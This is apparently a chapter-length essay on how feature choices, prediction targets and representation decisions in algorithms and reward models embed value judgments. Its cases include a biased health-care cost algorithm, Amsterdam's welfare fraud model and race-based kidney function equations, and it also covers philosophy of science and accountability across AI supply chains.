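| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighborhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
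| Education and behavior at school | 21% | 71% |

Most participants thus considered half the features unfair, although none of the ten was race or sex. The other 380 participants, who were closer to the US population in education and politics, ranked the features similarly but agreed less with one another.

To find out why, the researchers asked about eight properties of each feature, drawn from law and philosophy. Relevance mattered most, with each extra point on a seven-point scale multiplying the odds that a person would call the feature fair by 2.47. The next largest multiplier was 1.29, for whether the feature could cause someone to break bail. Reliability and whether people can choose the feature also raised the odds, while intrusion on privacy and the risk of a vicious cycle lowered them. The two properties related to discrimination had no statistically significant effect.

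One formula, with the same weights on the eight properties for every respondent, predicted about 88% of the fairness judgments. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues infer that people mostly reason the same way and disagree about facts, such as whether living in a dangerous neighborhood makes someone break bail. If they are right, evidence could settle some of these disagreements. But people who already dislike a feature may be quick to call it irrelevant, and the survey can't show which judgment came first.

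The weak effect of discrimination may also be specific to these ten features. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of such studies, reports that people considered race and political affiliation less fair to use than age and health status.

### How simplifying can cost both accuracy and equity

*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proved that simplifying a predictor, for example by leaving out features, can make it both less accurate and less equitable. Equity here means the share of successful applicants who come from a disadvantaged group. People often expect simple rules to be fairer because they are easier to inspect.

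One of their examples is a college that stops reading application essays. To put numbers on it, suppose the college has 90 places and 200 applicants with equal grades, half from well-funded schools and half from poorly funded ones. The college wants strong writers, who make up 60 of the applicants from well-funded schools and 30 of those from poorly funded ones. The table shows the average result of four ways to fill the places.

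| Who gets the 90 places | Strong writers | Students from poorly funded schools |
|---|---|---|
| A lottery among all applicants | 40.5 | 45 |
| Strong writers from poorly funded schools, then a lottery | 51.2 | 54.7 |
| A lottery among applicants from well-funded schools | 54 | 0 |
| All the strong writers | 90 | 30 |

Without essays, all 200 applicants look the same, so the college can only hold a lottery. Identifying the 30 strong writers from poorly funded schools and admitting them first improves on the lottery in both accuracy and equity. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple rule has an alternative like this. The alternative does at least as well on both measures for any number of places, and strictly better on both for some number of places.

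They also prove that simplifying creates a reason to discriminate. A college that reads every essay learns nothing more from the name of an applicant's school. Once it stops reading them, the name becomes informative, because 60% of applicants from well-funded schools write well and only 30% of those from poorly funded schools do. If the college wants as many strong writers as possible, it will take only applicants from well-funded schools. That raises the number of strong writers from 40.5 to 54 and leaves no places for applicants from poorly funded schools.

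Something similar may have happened in hiring. Some US cities and states barred employers from asking applicants about criminal records, partly to help groups with high conviction rates. In a large field experiment, Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after these bans. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see whether an applicant had a criminal record used race to guess who had one.

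The proofs depend on several assumptions:

- Once all the features are known, group membership makes no difference to an applicant's true value.
- The higher the value of a combination of features, the larger the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants who have it.
- Every combination occurs in both groups, and different sets of applicants don't have the same average value by coincidence.
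- A simple rule fixes some features, ignores the rest, and gives everyone in the resulting category the category's true average value.

Reading every essay, the most complete rule, admits more than twice as many strong writers as the lottery but fewer students from poorly funded schools, so the results don't imply that the most complete rule is the most equitable. The rule that improves on the lottery in both respects gives priority by group, which many supporters of exclusion would reject.

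These categories work like the hospital robot's merged states, which give every closed door the same average score. But the robot's engineers don't know the true averages, only what people approved. The first assumption also requires an unbiased measure of true value.

### Choosing what to predict

That measure is often the weakest part of a system. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used algorithm that helps US health systems choose patients for programs of extra care. The study used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

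Race was not among the algorithm's features. The gap came from its target, the quantity it was trained to predict. The developer had chosen next year's medical costs, and hospitals treated the score as a measure of medical need. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Likely reasons include barriers to getting care and worse treatment by doctors. An accurate forecast of costs therefore understates how sick Black patients are. In a simulation that removed this gap, the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

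The researchers then trained three new predictors, again without race, and changed only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients each predictor scored highest.

| Target | Their share of all costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
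| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three targets are defensible, and each predictor also did reasonably well on the other two. Yet the choice among them nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Doctors had a say in who joined the program, but they did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random among those with similar scores.

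The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the researchers and the developer changed the target to a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The form of the target can also matter. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes research on choosing taxpayers to audit, in which predicting how much tax someone misreported selected quite different people from predicting whether the amount exceeded a threshold. In the kidney interviews, the same choice arose between counting a patient's dependents and recording only whether the patient had any.

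### How a team arrives at a target

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed a team as it chose a target. One of the two researchers spent six months as a data scientist at a US company with a subsidiary that sold car dealers "leads", the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. The subsidiary wanted to sell better leads, and the target changed several times.

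1. The staff agreed that a good lead was someone a dealer would finance.
2. They planned to predict each dealer's decisions, but few dealers shared their records.
3. They turned to credit scores, which they had for about a tenth of leads and only as ranges, such as 476–525.
4. Different suppliers used overlapping ranges. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the team defined a good lead as anyone above 500.

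Each step made sense given the data, but the last definition would have helped different people than the original plan. Predicting dealers' decisions would have given almost every applicant some chance of reaching a dealer, but would also have repeated any prejudice in the dealers' past choices. The cutoff would have excluded everyone below 500, but it might have introduced dealers to people they had overlooked. Passi and Barocas don't consider either version clearly fairer.

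The team never explicitly discussed the ethics of the choice. Missing data, the price of buying more data and business needs influenced it much more than ethics did. The model did barely better than chance for people near the cutoff, and the company halted the project. This is one project at one company, although the researcher saw similar patterns in other projects there.

*Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020) argues that the people a system affects should take part at this stage. It says that Black Americans with experience of the health system would probably have prevented the use of cost as a measure of need. Amsterdam has since tried both consultation and the removal of sensitive features.

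### Amsterdam's welfare trial

In 2019, Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, a model that decides which welfare applications the city should investigate. An investigation can involve bank records and home visits. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city chose the model's features. An older scoring system had used education, neighborhood, parenthood and gender. Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality, age and likely proxies for them, such as postal codes.

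The city also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. In response to the council's feedback, the city used fewer features and dropped age. But the council wanted the project stopped, because it thought such a system was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. No choice of features could have resolved that objection, and the city went ahead with the project.

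The city trained the model on past investigations, each labeled by whether the application had been "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyzed the results using several definitions of fairness. In the table, a "sound" application is one that didn't need investigation.

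| Measure for the first model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flagged despite a sound application, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged, as a share of those with sound applications | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Sound applications, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests a bias against Dutch ones. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, an imperfect model generally can't equalize all four. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants fared about 30% worse than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality fared almost twice as badly as those with a Western one.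 Removing nationality from the features had not prevented these gaps.

To close the gap, the city kept nationality out of the model's inputs but had to use it to weight past cases in training. The gap nearly disappeared on the city's chosen measure, but it grew on the last measure in the table, and the model put full-time parents at a greater disadvantage than before.

In mid-2023, the city tried the adjusted model on live applications, and the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to needlessly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to needlessly flag women than men. Caseworkers had shown the same pattern when the city tested their decisions earlier. The project was meant to reduce the number of investigations, but the number mostly rose, and investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than before. The city shelved the model that November.

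Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cutoff for flagging was too low. More than half of the training cases were labeled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of recipients. This could explain the extra investigations, but the reversal remains unexplained. The published gaps have no margins of error, so chance may have contributed. In its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, the city lists the model as out of use but still says it treats groups more equally than staff do.

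### From predictions to approval

Much of this applies to reward models. Developers could hide a user's nationality from a reward model, but spelling and dialect would remain in the text as proxies. If the hospital robot's features leave out noise, its learned reward gives weight to speed instead, much as the college that doesn't see essays relies on the name of the school. The question on a rating form, usually "Which response is better?", is a proxy for what developers want to know, as cost was for need.

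The way researchers found the errors doesn't carry over to reward models. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the algorithm's scores with diagnoses and blood tests, which the developer had not used as the algorithm's target. Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they held back from training, which come from the same kind of raters using the same form. Passi and Barocas point out that if the training and test labels contain the same error, testing can't reveal it. For example, a reward model that rewards confidence instead of accuracy will pass the test if the raters mistook one for the other.

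The difference is one of degree. Counting chronic conditions is also a choice about what need means, and Amsterdam's label was already a human judgment. Developers can check the outcomes of some approved behavior, such as whether patients slept better when the robot took quieter routes. For a condolence letter, though, they can only collect more opinions, and if those conflict with the old ones, they have no measurement comparable to a blood test to decide between them.

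## Are these value judgments or technical ones?

An engineer who leaves noise out of the hospital robot's features might call the decision technical, because she picked the features that best predicted the nurses' choices. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about a similar defense. Under the "value-free ideal", scientists' values may influence what they study, but not what they conclude from the evidence. *For Values in Science* (Brown, 2024) reports a near-consensus among specialists that the ideal is untenable, although new defenses of it appear regularly.

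### Filling the gap between data and conclusions

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), Johnson asks whether even a superhuman engineer, free of commercial pressure and self-interest, could build a value-free learning system. Johnson starts from underdetermination, the fact that any finite body of evidence fits many conclusions. For example, the nurse's approval of run A fits both a preference for quiet and a preference for speed. Something besides the evidence has to narrow the options, and Johnson calls this a canon of inference.

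Defenders of the ideal accept this but reply that the canons can all be epistemic, meaning that they serve truth or knowledge rather than social or moral aims. Thomas Kuhn's list of such canons includes accuracy, consistency, simplicity, breadth of scope and fruitfulness. Johnson responds that nobody can separate epistemic canons from social ones, and gives two arguments for this, both based on the work of the philosopher Helen Longino.

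One argument concerns how people justify their criteria for choosing theories and models. Kuhn's criteria include consistency with accepted theories. Longino instead prefers novelty, because accepted theories have often made gender invisible. If that is a political reason to prefer novelty, then being satisfied with accepted theories is a political reason to prefer consistency. Similarly, if an engineer prefers a simple model to a flexible one, we can ask why simplicity should matter in that case. Johnson expects the answer to mention the system's purpose and setting, which depend on social aims.

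The other argument is that a canon can absorb values from the setting where people apply it. In 1992, US regulators approved the sleeping drug Ambien with the same recommended dose for men and women, because the trials had ignored average differences in metabolism. Twenty years later, research showed that women had been getting nearly twice the right dose, which left many unfit to drive the next morning. One dose for everyone was the simpler assumption only because researchers took men as the standard case. The hospital's engineers make a similar assumption when they treat every closed door as the same state.

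Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, gives an argument meant to apply to any subject matter. It starts from the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method beats the others without assumptions about the problem. Accuracy alone therefore can't be a reason to prefer one theory to another. Neither can simplicity, if the only reason to trust it is that simple theories tend to be accurate. Dotan concludes that the natural way to choose between theories is to use non-epistemic values.

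### The cost of being wrong

Another argument concerns errors. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, points out that evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, and Johnson applies it to programs that detect people in images. An accuracy of 75% may be acceptable for switching on office lights, but a self-driving car needs nearly perfect accuracy.

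Critics objected that scientists could simply report a probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner replied that anyone who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. Defenders of the ideal answer that having a degree of confidence in a hypothesis isn't the same as accepting it. Johnson grants this for the sake of argument, but notes that this defense would cover few real systems, because most of them also make decisions. Systems trained on reward models do too. The robot's 5-minute model could be described as merely forecasting a 23% chance that the nurse would take the quieter, slower run, but training then steers the robot toward the faster one.

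Rudner also discusses Rudolf Carnap's view that people must choose a language for describing things before they can ask factual questions in it, and that this choice is practical. Rudner calls the choice a value question, like choosing between a Democratic and a Republican administration. A feature map is a language in this sense, since it determines which facts about a run the reward model can use.

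Heather Douglas has extended the argument from inductive risk to choices that scientists make well before they accept a conclusion, such as which methods and data to use. Lewens (2025), in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*, explains that Douglas gives values only an indirect role in weighing evidence. The hardship of relocating a coastal town unnecessarily is a reason to demand strong evidence that the coast will collapse, but it doesn't make a collapse less likely. Justin Biddle finds decisions about risk at six stages in the development of systems that predict reoffending, from framing the problem to deciding how much to disclose about the finished system.

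In reward learning, an engineer may have to judge how bad errors are before the raters do, even though they seem to take over that job. When raters give entering a harmless room +1 and interrupting a medical procedure −5, they supply the judgment, and the engineer only has to do the arithmetic. But she first has to decide whether to buy a sensor that can tell the two kinds of room apart, and she can't conclude that it isn't worth the money without a view of how bad an interruption is.

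### Reasons that come from the domain

Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* (2025) agrees that data underdetermine conclusions but denies that this alone brings in social values. People can also use beliefs about the subject to reach conclusions that the data don't settle. A chemist who believes that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form can generalize from a few samples of a salt. The belief may be false, but her motive for relying on it is epistemic because she thinks it is true.

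Sterkenburg's main example is a program for reading handwritten digits that Yann LeCun and colleagues developed in 1989 using zip codes from US mail. They chose a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns everywhere in an image. This choice builds in the assumptions that a pattern that helps to identify a digit in one place will also help elsewhere, and that small shifts don't change which digit it is. Like state abstraction, the design makes the program treat some different inputs alike, and the reasons for it are facts about shapes.

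The example also provides an answer to Dotan. Sterkenburg accepts that every method needs an inductive bias, but engineers don't have to justify theirs by a general virtue such as simplicity. They can choose it because they expect it to be accurate for digits. Someone could still ask what ultimately justifies such expectations, as David Hume did in the 18th century. If Hume's skepticism is right, nothing can justify them, including social values.

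Sterkenburg doesn't conclude that machine learning is value-free, because building a working system also involves choices that knowledge of the subject doesn't settle. LeCun's team wanted as few misread digits as possible, but their training method required a measure of error that changes smoothly, so they minimized squared differences instead. They also had to choose starting weights, and theirs were not clearly the best. Such choices depend partly on convenience and how much computation they require. Sterkenburg leaves open whether these practical reasons belong with ethical and social values. The paper also sets aside inductive risk, which philosophers generally consider the strongest argument against the value-free ideal.

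### Causes, motives and justifications

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "value-laden". In *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, Ward distinguishes four ways a choice can involve non-epistemic values. Representation choices provide examples of all four.

| How the value relates to the choice | Example |
|---|---|
| It motivates the choice | Ovalle and colleagues accepted more errors on "he" in order to reduce errors on "xe" |
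| It influences the choice without motivating the person who makes it | Developers who build on Liu and colleagues' reward models get small base models, which Liu and colleagues chose partly to save money |
| The choice helps or harms it | Leaving past treatment out of a sepsis system's inputs raised the doses it recommended |
| It justifies the choice | Equal treatment is a reason for a city to leave nationality out of a fraud model, whatever its staff had in mind |

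Values are so easy to find among a choice's causes and effects that finding them there settles little. Some value lies behind every decision to build a system, and any choice that can lead to serious errors affects something people care about. Motives can differ between engineers who make the same choice. One might leave out noise to save the cost of a microphone, and another because she thinks deliveries matter more than sleep, but their robots would behave identically. Justifications are more useful because other people can examine them without knowing what the engineer was thinking. Ward also thinks the argument from inductive risk makes most sense as a claim about justification.

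The distinction helps with an objection called the randomizer reply, which says that when the evidence leaves a choice open, a scientist could flip a coin, and then no value would have to guide her. An engineer could choose between 5-minute and 20-minute units this way. No value would motivate the result, but it could still make the ward louder or quieter, and a patient could ask why a coin should decide that. The engineer could reasonably answer "because it doesn't matter" if she were choosing between two equivalent file formats, but if she said this about the ward, she would be taking a position on how much quiet matters.

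### When the thing to predict is itself a value

Sterkenburg's defense works well for digits because a 7 shifted slightly is still a 7, whatever anyone considers good. The corresponding assumption for the robot is that its position across the corridor doesn't affect how good its route is. This is also a belief about the domain, but here the domain is what people value. So an engineer who says her features match the facts about which routes are good has already taken a position on what is good.

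She can avoid this by claiming instead that the nurses would rate these two positions alike if someone asked them, which is an ordinary prediction that a survey could refute. On this reading, Sterkenburg's defense also covers rewards, and many representation choices are as technical as the design of the digit reader. For example, recording the signed difference between spoon and mouth was a technical mistake that led a feeding robot to move the spoon behind the person's head.

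But someone has to decide which fact about the raters counts. Lewens discusses Anna Alexandrova's view that scientists often test "mixed" hypotheses, whose terms nobody can define without considering values. One approach is to settle the definition on ethical grounds first and gather evidence afterward. For example, developers could define a good response as one that most raters would choose, and treat the rest as prediction. Lewens uses a case from conservation biology to argue that values can enter again when scientists weigh the evidence.

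A definition based on approval data is incomplete until someone specifies who the raters are and what they are asked. The coin-flip and side-by-side studies found that the same people can give different answers when the format of the question changes. What people would say under each format is a matter of fact, so an engineer needs a reason to use the answers from one format rather than another. She may also have reason to overrule the raters, for instance if they mistake confidence for accuracy.

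When data are sparse, the feature map also determines the scores of cases that nobody will ever ask about. Anderson argues in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* that values guide research illegitimately when they drive it to a predetermined conclusion. If the robot has no feature for noise or anything correlated with it, the conclusion that noise doesn't matter is predetermined, because no set of approvals could overturn it. The engineer may not have intended this, and so may not be guilty of what Anderson describes, but the nurses still can't correct the result.

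### Hard choices

Sometimes people may have no settled view, so there is no fact about what they would say. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, criticize research on value alignment, the effort to build systems that learn human values, for assuming that a definite set of preferences already exists. They distinguish uncertainty about a norm, which a system can reduce by learning, from indeterminacy, where people have no agreed standard for it to learn. Gilbert (2021), in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, notes that the concept of jaywalking arose only after cars had changed how roads worked. An earlier survey of pedestrians could not have revealed their views on it.

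Vague words raise a similar problem. Suppose nurses object when the robot comes "too close" to a bed. Dobbe and colleagues compare three views of vagueness, using the puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap. The first is that an exact boundary exists even if nobody knows it, in which case more approval data may help to find it. The second is that a community's usage sets the boundary, so two wards could have different ones. The third is that no single boundary is correct, even given complete knowledge of the world. An engineer who adds a feature for "within one meter of the bed" draws a boundary anyway, and if the third view is right, no evidence can show that it is correct.

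Dobbe and colleagues also use Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par". Such options are about equally important but so different in kind that neither is better, nor are they exactly equal. Chang calls a decision between them a hard choice. The nurses who were torn between a quieter run and one that kept its distance from a patient may have faced a hard choice. A reward model can't represent parity because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

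An earlier version of the paper, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), quotes Chang's argument that a person can resolve a hard choice by committing to one option, which creates a new reason for it. Dobbe and colleagues apply the idea to groups, where the choice becomes political because people have different interests and unequal power. When engineers select features, they can leave out something people may want to argue about, or encode it in a form that excludes some objections. They take a side whether they include or leave out a disputed feature, such as a kidney patient's dependents. If people still disagree, Dobbe and colleagues want developers to keep open the option of not building the system.

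Chang thinks a machine should stop when it meets a hard choice and wait for a person. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) questions whether machines must be able to recognize such choices, because people have long relied on ordinary software that can't. Chang also holds that picking at random is never permissible in itself when options are on a par, while the paper allows it in some hard choices. Even if the paper is right, an engineer who wants to flip a coin between two feature maps should first find out whether she is facing a hard choice or a question that has an answer.

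### A test for representation choices

Two questions can help her find out:

1. If engineers trained reward models on the same approval data with each representation they could reasonably have used, would the models rank any cases the system is likely to meet differently?
2. If so, could evidence settle which ranking is right? The evidence might be a measurement that everyone accepts, or agreement among the people affected that holds up when someone asks them in a different way.

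A choice is technical if the answer to the first question is no or the answer to the second is yes. Otherwise it is a value judgment as defined earlier.

| Choice | Do the rankings differ? | Could evidence settle it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faster tokenizer that leaves every score unchanged | No | Not needed | Technical |
| Signed difference or distance between spoon and mouth | Yes | Yes, since nobody wants food behind their head | Technical |
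| 5-minute or 20-minute units | Yes, with few comparisons | Probably, by asking nurses about quieter, slower runs | Technical |
| Number of dependents, or only whether there are any | Yes | No, because people disagree | Value judgment |
| Llama or Gemma as the base model | Yes, for example on "freedom" and "love" | Probably not | Value judgment |

A technical choice, such as the choice of unit, can still have a value judgment attached to it. An engineer who adopts 5-minute units without asking any nurses about quieter, slower runs is making a prediction about the nurses that may be wrong. By Rudner's argument, her decision not to check that prediction is a value judgment, because it depends on how much she thinks a mistake would matter.

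The test also gives a strange result for random seeds because it ignores motives. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models often disagreed about the best response when only their seeds differed. If some of those responses differ in ways that people dispute, choosing a seed counts as a value judgment under this test, although no engineer could have a reason to favor one seed over another. The label applies more naturally to the engineer's decision to act on one seed's ranking instead of averaging several or asking people about the cases where the rankings disagree, because she can give reasons for that decision.

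## Who is accountable for a representation choice

A patient kept awake by the hospital robot may ask who is responsible for the noise, which can mean three things. The engineer who left noise out of the features helped cause the problem. The hospital's director may be accountable, meaning she has to explain and justify the decision to patients, even if she never saw the list of features. The robot's manufacturer may be liable, meaning the law makes it pay compensation.

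*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) combines two ideas. The philosopher Joel Feinberg holds that people are to blame for a harm if their own faulty actions caused it. The political scientist Mark Bovens holds that accountability needs a forum, such as a regulator or an oversight committee, that can demand an explanation, judge it and perhaps impose a penalty. An engineer can be to blame for a harm and never have to explain herself, if no forum has the power to make her.

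What an engineer has to explain depends on whether her choice was technical or a value judgment. If she recorded the signed difference between spoon and mouth, she should explain how she tested it. If she recorded only whether a kidney patient has any dependents, no test could have shown that she was right, so she owes people her reasons for that judgment and an account of who had a say in it.

### Many hands

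Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, warned that computers were making it harder to find anyone who would answer for harm. One obstacle she described is "many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no one is clearly to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part. Many of the people involved could have acted differently, but it is hard to single one out.

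Cooper and colleagues think machine learning makes this worse, because developers build on pretrained models that many other people helped create. Machine learning also gives developers new excuses. If a model detects tumors with the promised 94% accuracy, they can describe every missed tumor as expected error. The engineers of the robot arm that spun instead of reaching its target could also have pointed to their reward model's high accuracy, although the irrelevant inputs they had given it caused the failure.

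### One choice followed through the chain

Suppose a hospital in India offers patients a health assistant that answers in Hindi. In long conversations, it tends to leave out the safety warning that its English version puts at the end. This is because of the token limit described earlier, under which the reward model received only the first 16,000 tokens of a conversation. Hindi needs so many more tokens than English that the software cut off the end of long Hindi conversations, so a warning there never raised the answer's score.

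| Who | What they did | What they could have known | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer's authors | Built the vocabulary from mostly English text | That Hindi would need more tokens | The sample of text |
| Base model's developer | Trained a model on that vocabulary and released it | The same | The vocabulary, but only cheaply before pretraining |
| Reward model's trainer | Capped the input at 16,000 tokens | How many Hindi conversations the cap would cut | The cap |
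| Hospital | Offered the assistant in Hindi | That long answers lacked warnings | Whether to test it or offer it at all |
| Raters | Preferred answers with warnings | Nothing about tokens | Nothing |

These conversations would have fit if the tokenizer had treated Hindi like English, or if the cap had been much higher. The tokenizer's developers and the reward model's trainer therefore both caused the problem, and each can blame the other. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, calls this a "nobody's fault" environment.

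According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), an organization like the hospital may not know about such a risk because its suppliers keep what they know confidential, because they don't realize they have created a risk, or because the risk arises only when their components interact, as it does here. Under the paper's proposal, the hospital would remain primarily responsible, but regulators would also consider how much each supplier contributed to the risk, knew about it, controlled it and could have prevented it.

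By those criteria, the reward model's trainer has the most to explain about the cap. She could have counted the truncated conversations in each language, and raising the cap takes far less work than retraining a base model. The hospital has to answer to its patients, because it knew they wrote in Hindi and it could have read some long answers before launch. If the trainer had clearly labeled the reward model English-only, more responsibility would shift to whoever used it for Hindi.

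In practice, someone would first have to find out why the warnings were missing. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) compares AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup, because different combinations can produce the same model behavior. A shortage of Hindi comparisons might also explain the missing warnings. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a cause as a technical problem that people can solve. The trainer could check whether the cap was the cause by scoring the same answers again with a longer one, but the hospital probably couldn't, because it may have no access to the reward model.

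### Where developers place responsibility

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. Most acknowledged that AI could do harm but thought preventing it was someone else's job, almost always someone outside their team.

Their place in the chain determined which other people they had in mind. Those who made general-purpose tools thought the uses were too varied for them to control. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to make gun barrels. An engineer who assembled a translation demo from existing components said his team didn't take full responsibility for the framework because others had built it. He expected the next engineer to know about bias and thought that "the final responsibility lies at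 the client's side". Further along the chain, the technical lead of a company that makes virtual-reality software for defense clients was relieved that program managers kept him away from users.

Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that engineers can work on one without knowing the details of the others. Modularity makes large projects manageable, but it also gives engineers a respectable reason not to ask what happens elsewhere. Participants often described their decisions as if nobody had made them. The translation engineer, for instance, said the data "was taken from official available sources".

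Some participants did act on their concerns. A team that built a body scanner tried it on themselves and discussed how it felt. Another team was asked to track garment workers. One of its engineers watched the videos, saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and worried that the software would count their breaks as idleness. Her team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. In both cases, developers had seen the effects on particular people, which someone who sets a token limit rarely does.

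The study recruited partly through existing contacts, and all but one of the participants were men, so it can't show how common these attitudes are. It also dealt mainly with harmful uses, not with representation. But other research suggests similar attitudes. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) found that developers left the main responsibility to users and thought of harm mostly as physical harm. Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices*, lists perceived neutrality among four common barriers to responsible work. An engineer who regards a feature map as neutral has no reason to think she owes anyone an explanation for it.

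### The race term in kidney equations

In US kidney medicine, people found a questionable feature, removed it and tried to make up for its effects. Doctors judge kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which laboratories calculate from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. In 1999, researchers changed the equation to adjust the results of Black patients. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), they relied on a false theory about differences in creatinine levels and on studies with few Black participants.

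*Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) explains that the adjustment made a Black patient's kidneys appear healthier than those of a non-Black patient with the same creatinine, age and sex. WHYY, a public broadcaster, reports that the adjustment could overestimate kidney function by as much as 16%. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* describes how patients can start to accrue waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR falls below 20, so an overestimate could delay that start. If a patient's eGFR is 18 without the adjustment, a 16% increase raises it to 18 × 1.16, or about 20.9, which is above the threshold. The patient would start to accrue time only when the unadjusted figure fell below 20/1.16, or about 17.2.

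Medical students, residents and fellows led the criticism, according to the National Kidney Foundation's *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases* (2021). The foundation and the American Society of Nephrology (ASN) had set up a task force in 2020. The same release announced that the task force had recommended a new equation without race in September 2021. Researchers had refitted the equation to data without the race term instead of simply deleting the term.

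The task force's report, *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation*, gives four reasons for the choice. The equation doesn't include race, its developers used data from a diverse group, every laboratory could adopt it immediately, and its potential harms don't fall disproportionately on any one group. The last reason is a value judgment about who should bear the remaining errors, which can't be decided on accuracy alone. By stating it openly, the task force allowed critics to dispute it.

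The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplants, banned race-based calculations in July 2022. The ban didn't help Black patients already on the list who had started accruing waiting time too late, so in December 2022 the network's board voted unanimously to correct it (OPTN, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*). From January 2023, every kidney program had a year to search its list for affected patients and request corrections.

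The table combines official figures from Howell's *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (2024) with figures from a later study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, as reported by HealthDay (2026) and The Philadelphia Inquirer.

| | By January 2024 | By June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with corrected waiting times | 13,528 | 21,119 |
| Median time restored | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
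| Transplants among these patients | 2,867 | 7,484 |

Many of these patients would have received a kidney anyway. Khazanchi and colleagues estimated the policy's effect by comparing transplant rates before and after it began. The rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings and then declined slowly. The rate for other candidates didn't change significantly.

The correction is incomplete. Fewer than a third of Black candidates received extra time. Some of the rest had never had the test before their kidneys failed, but others may have missed out because their hospital couldn't find old records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that of 274 eligible patients at one transplant center, 109 received a correction and 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records. All 230 active programs had confirmed that they had submitted every required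 correction. Poff (2025), in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, describes a later proposal that programs also document how they search for records and tell each candidate the result.

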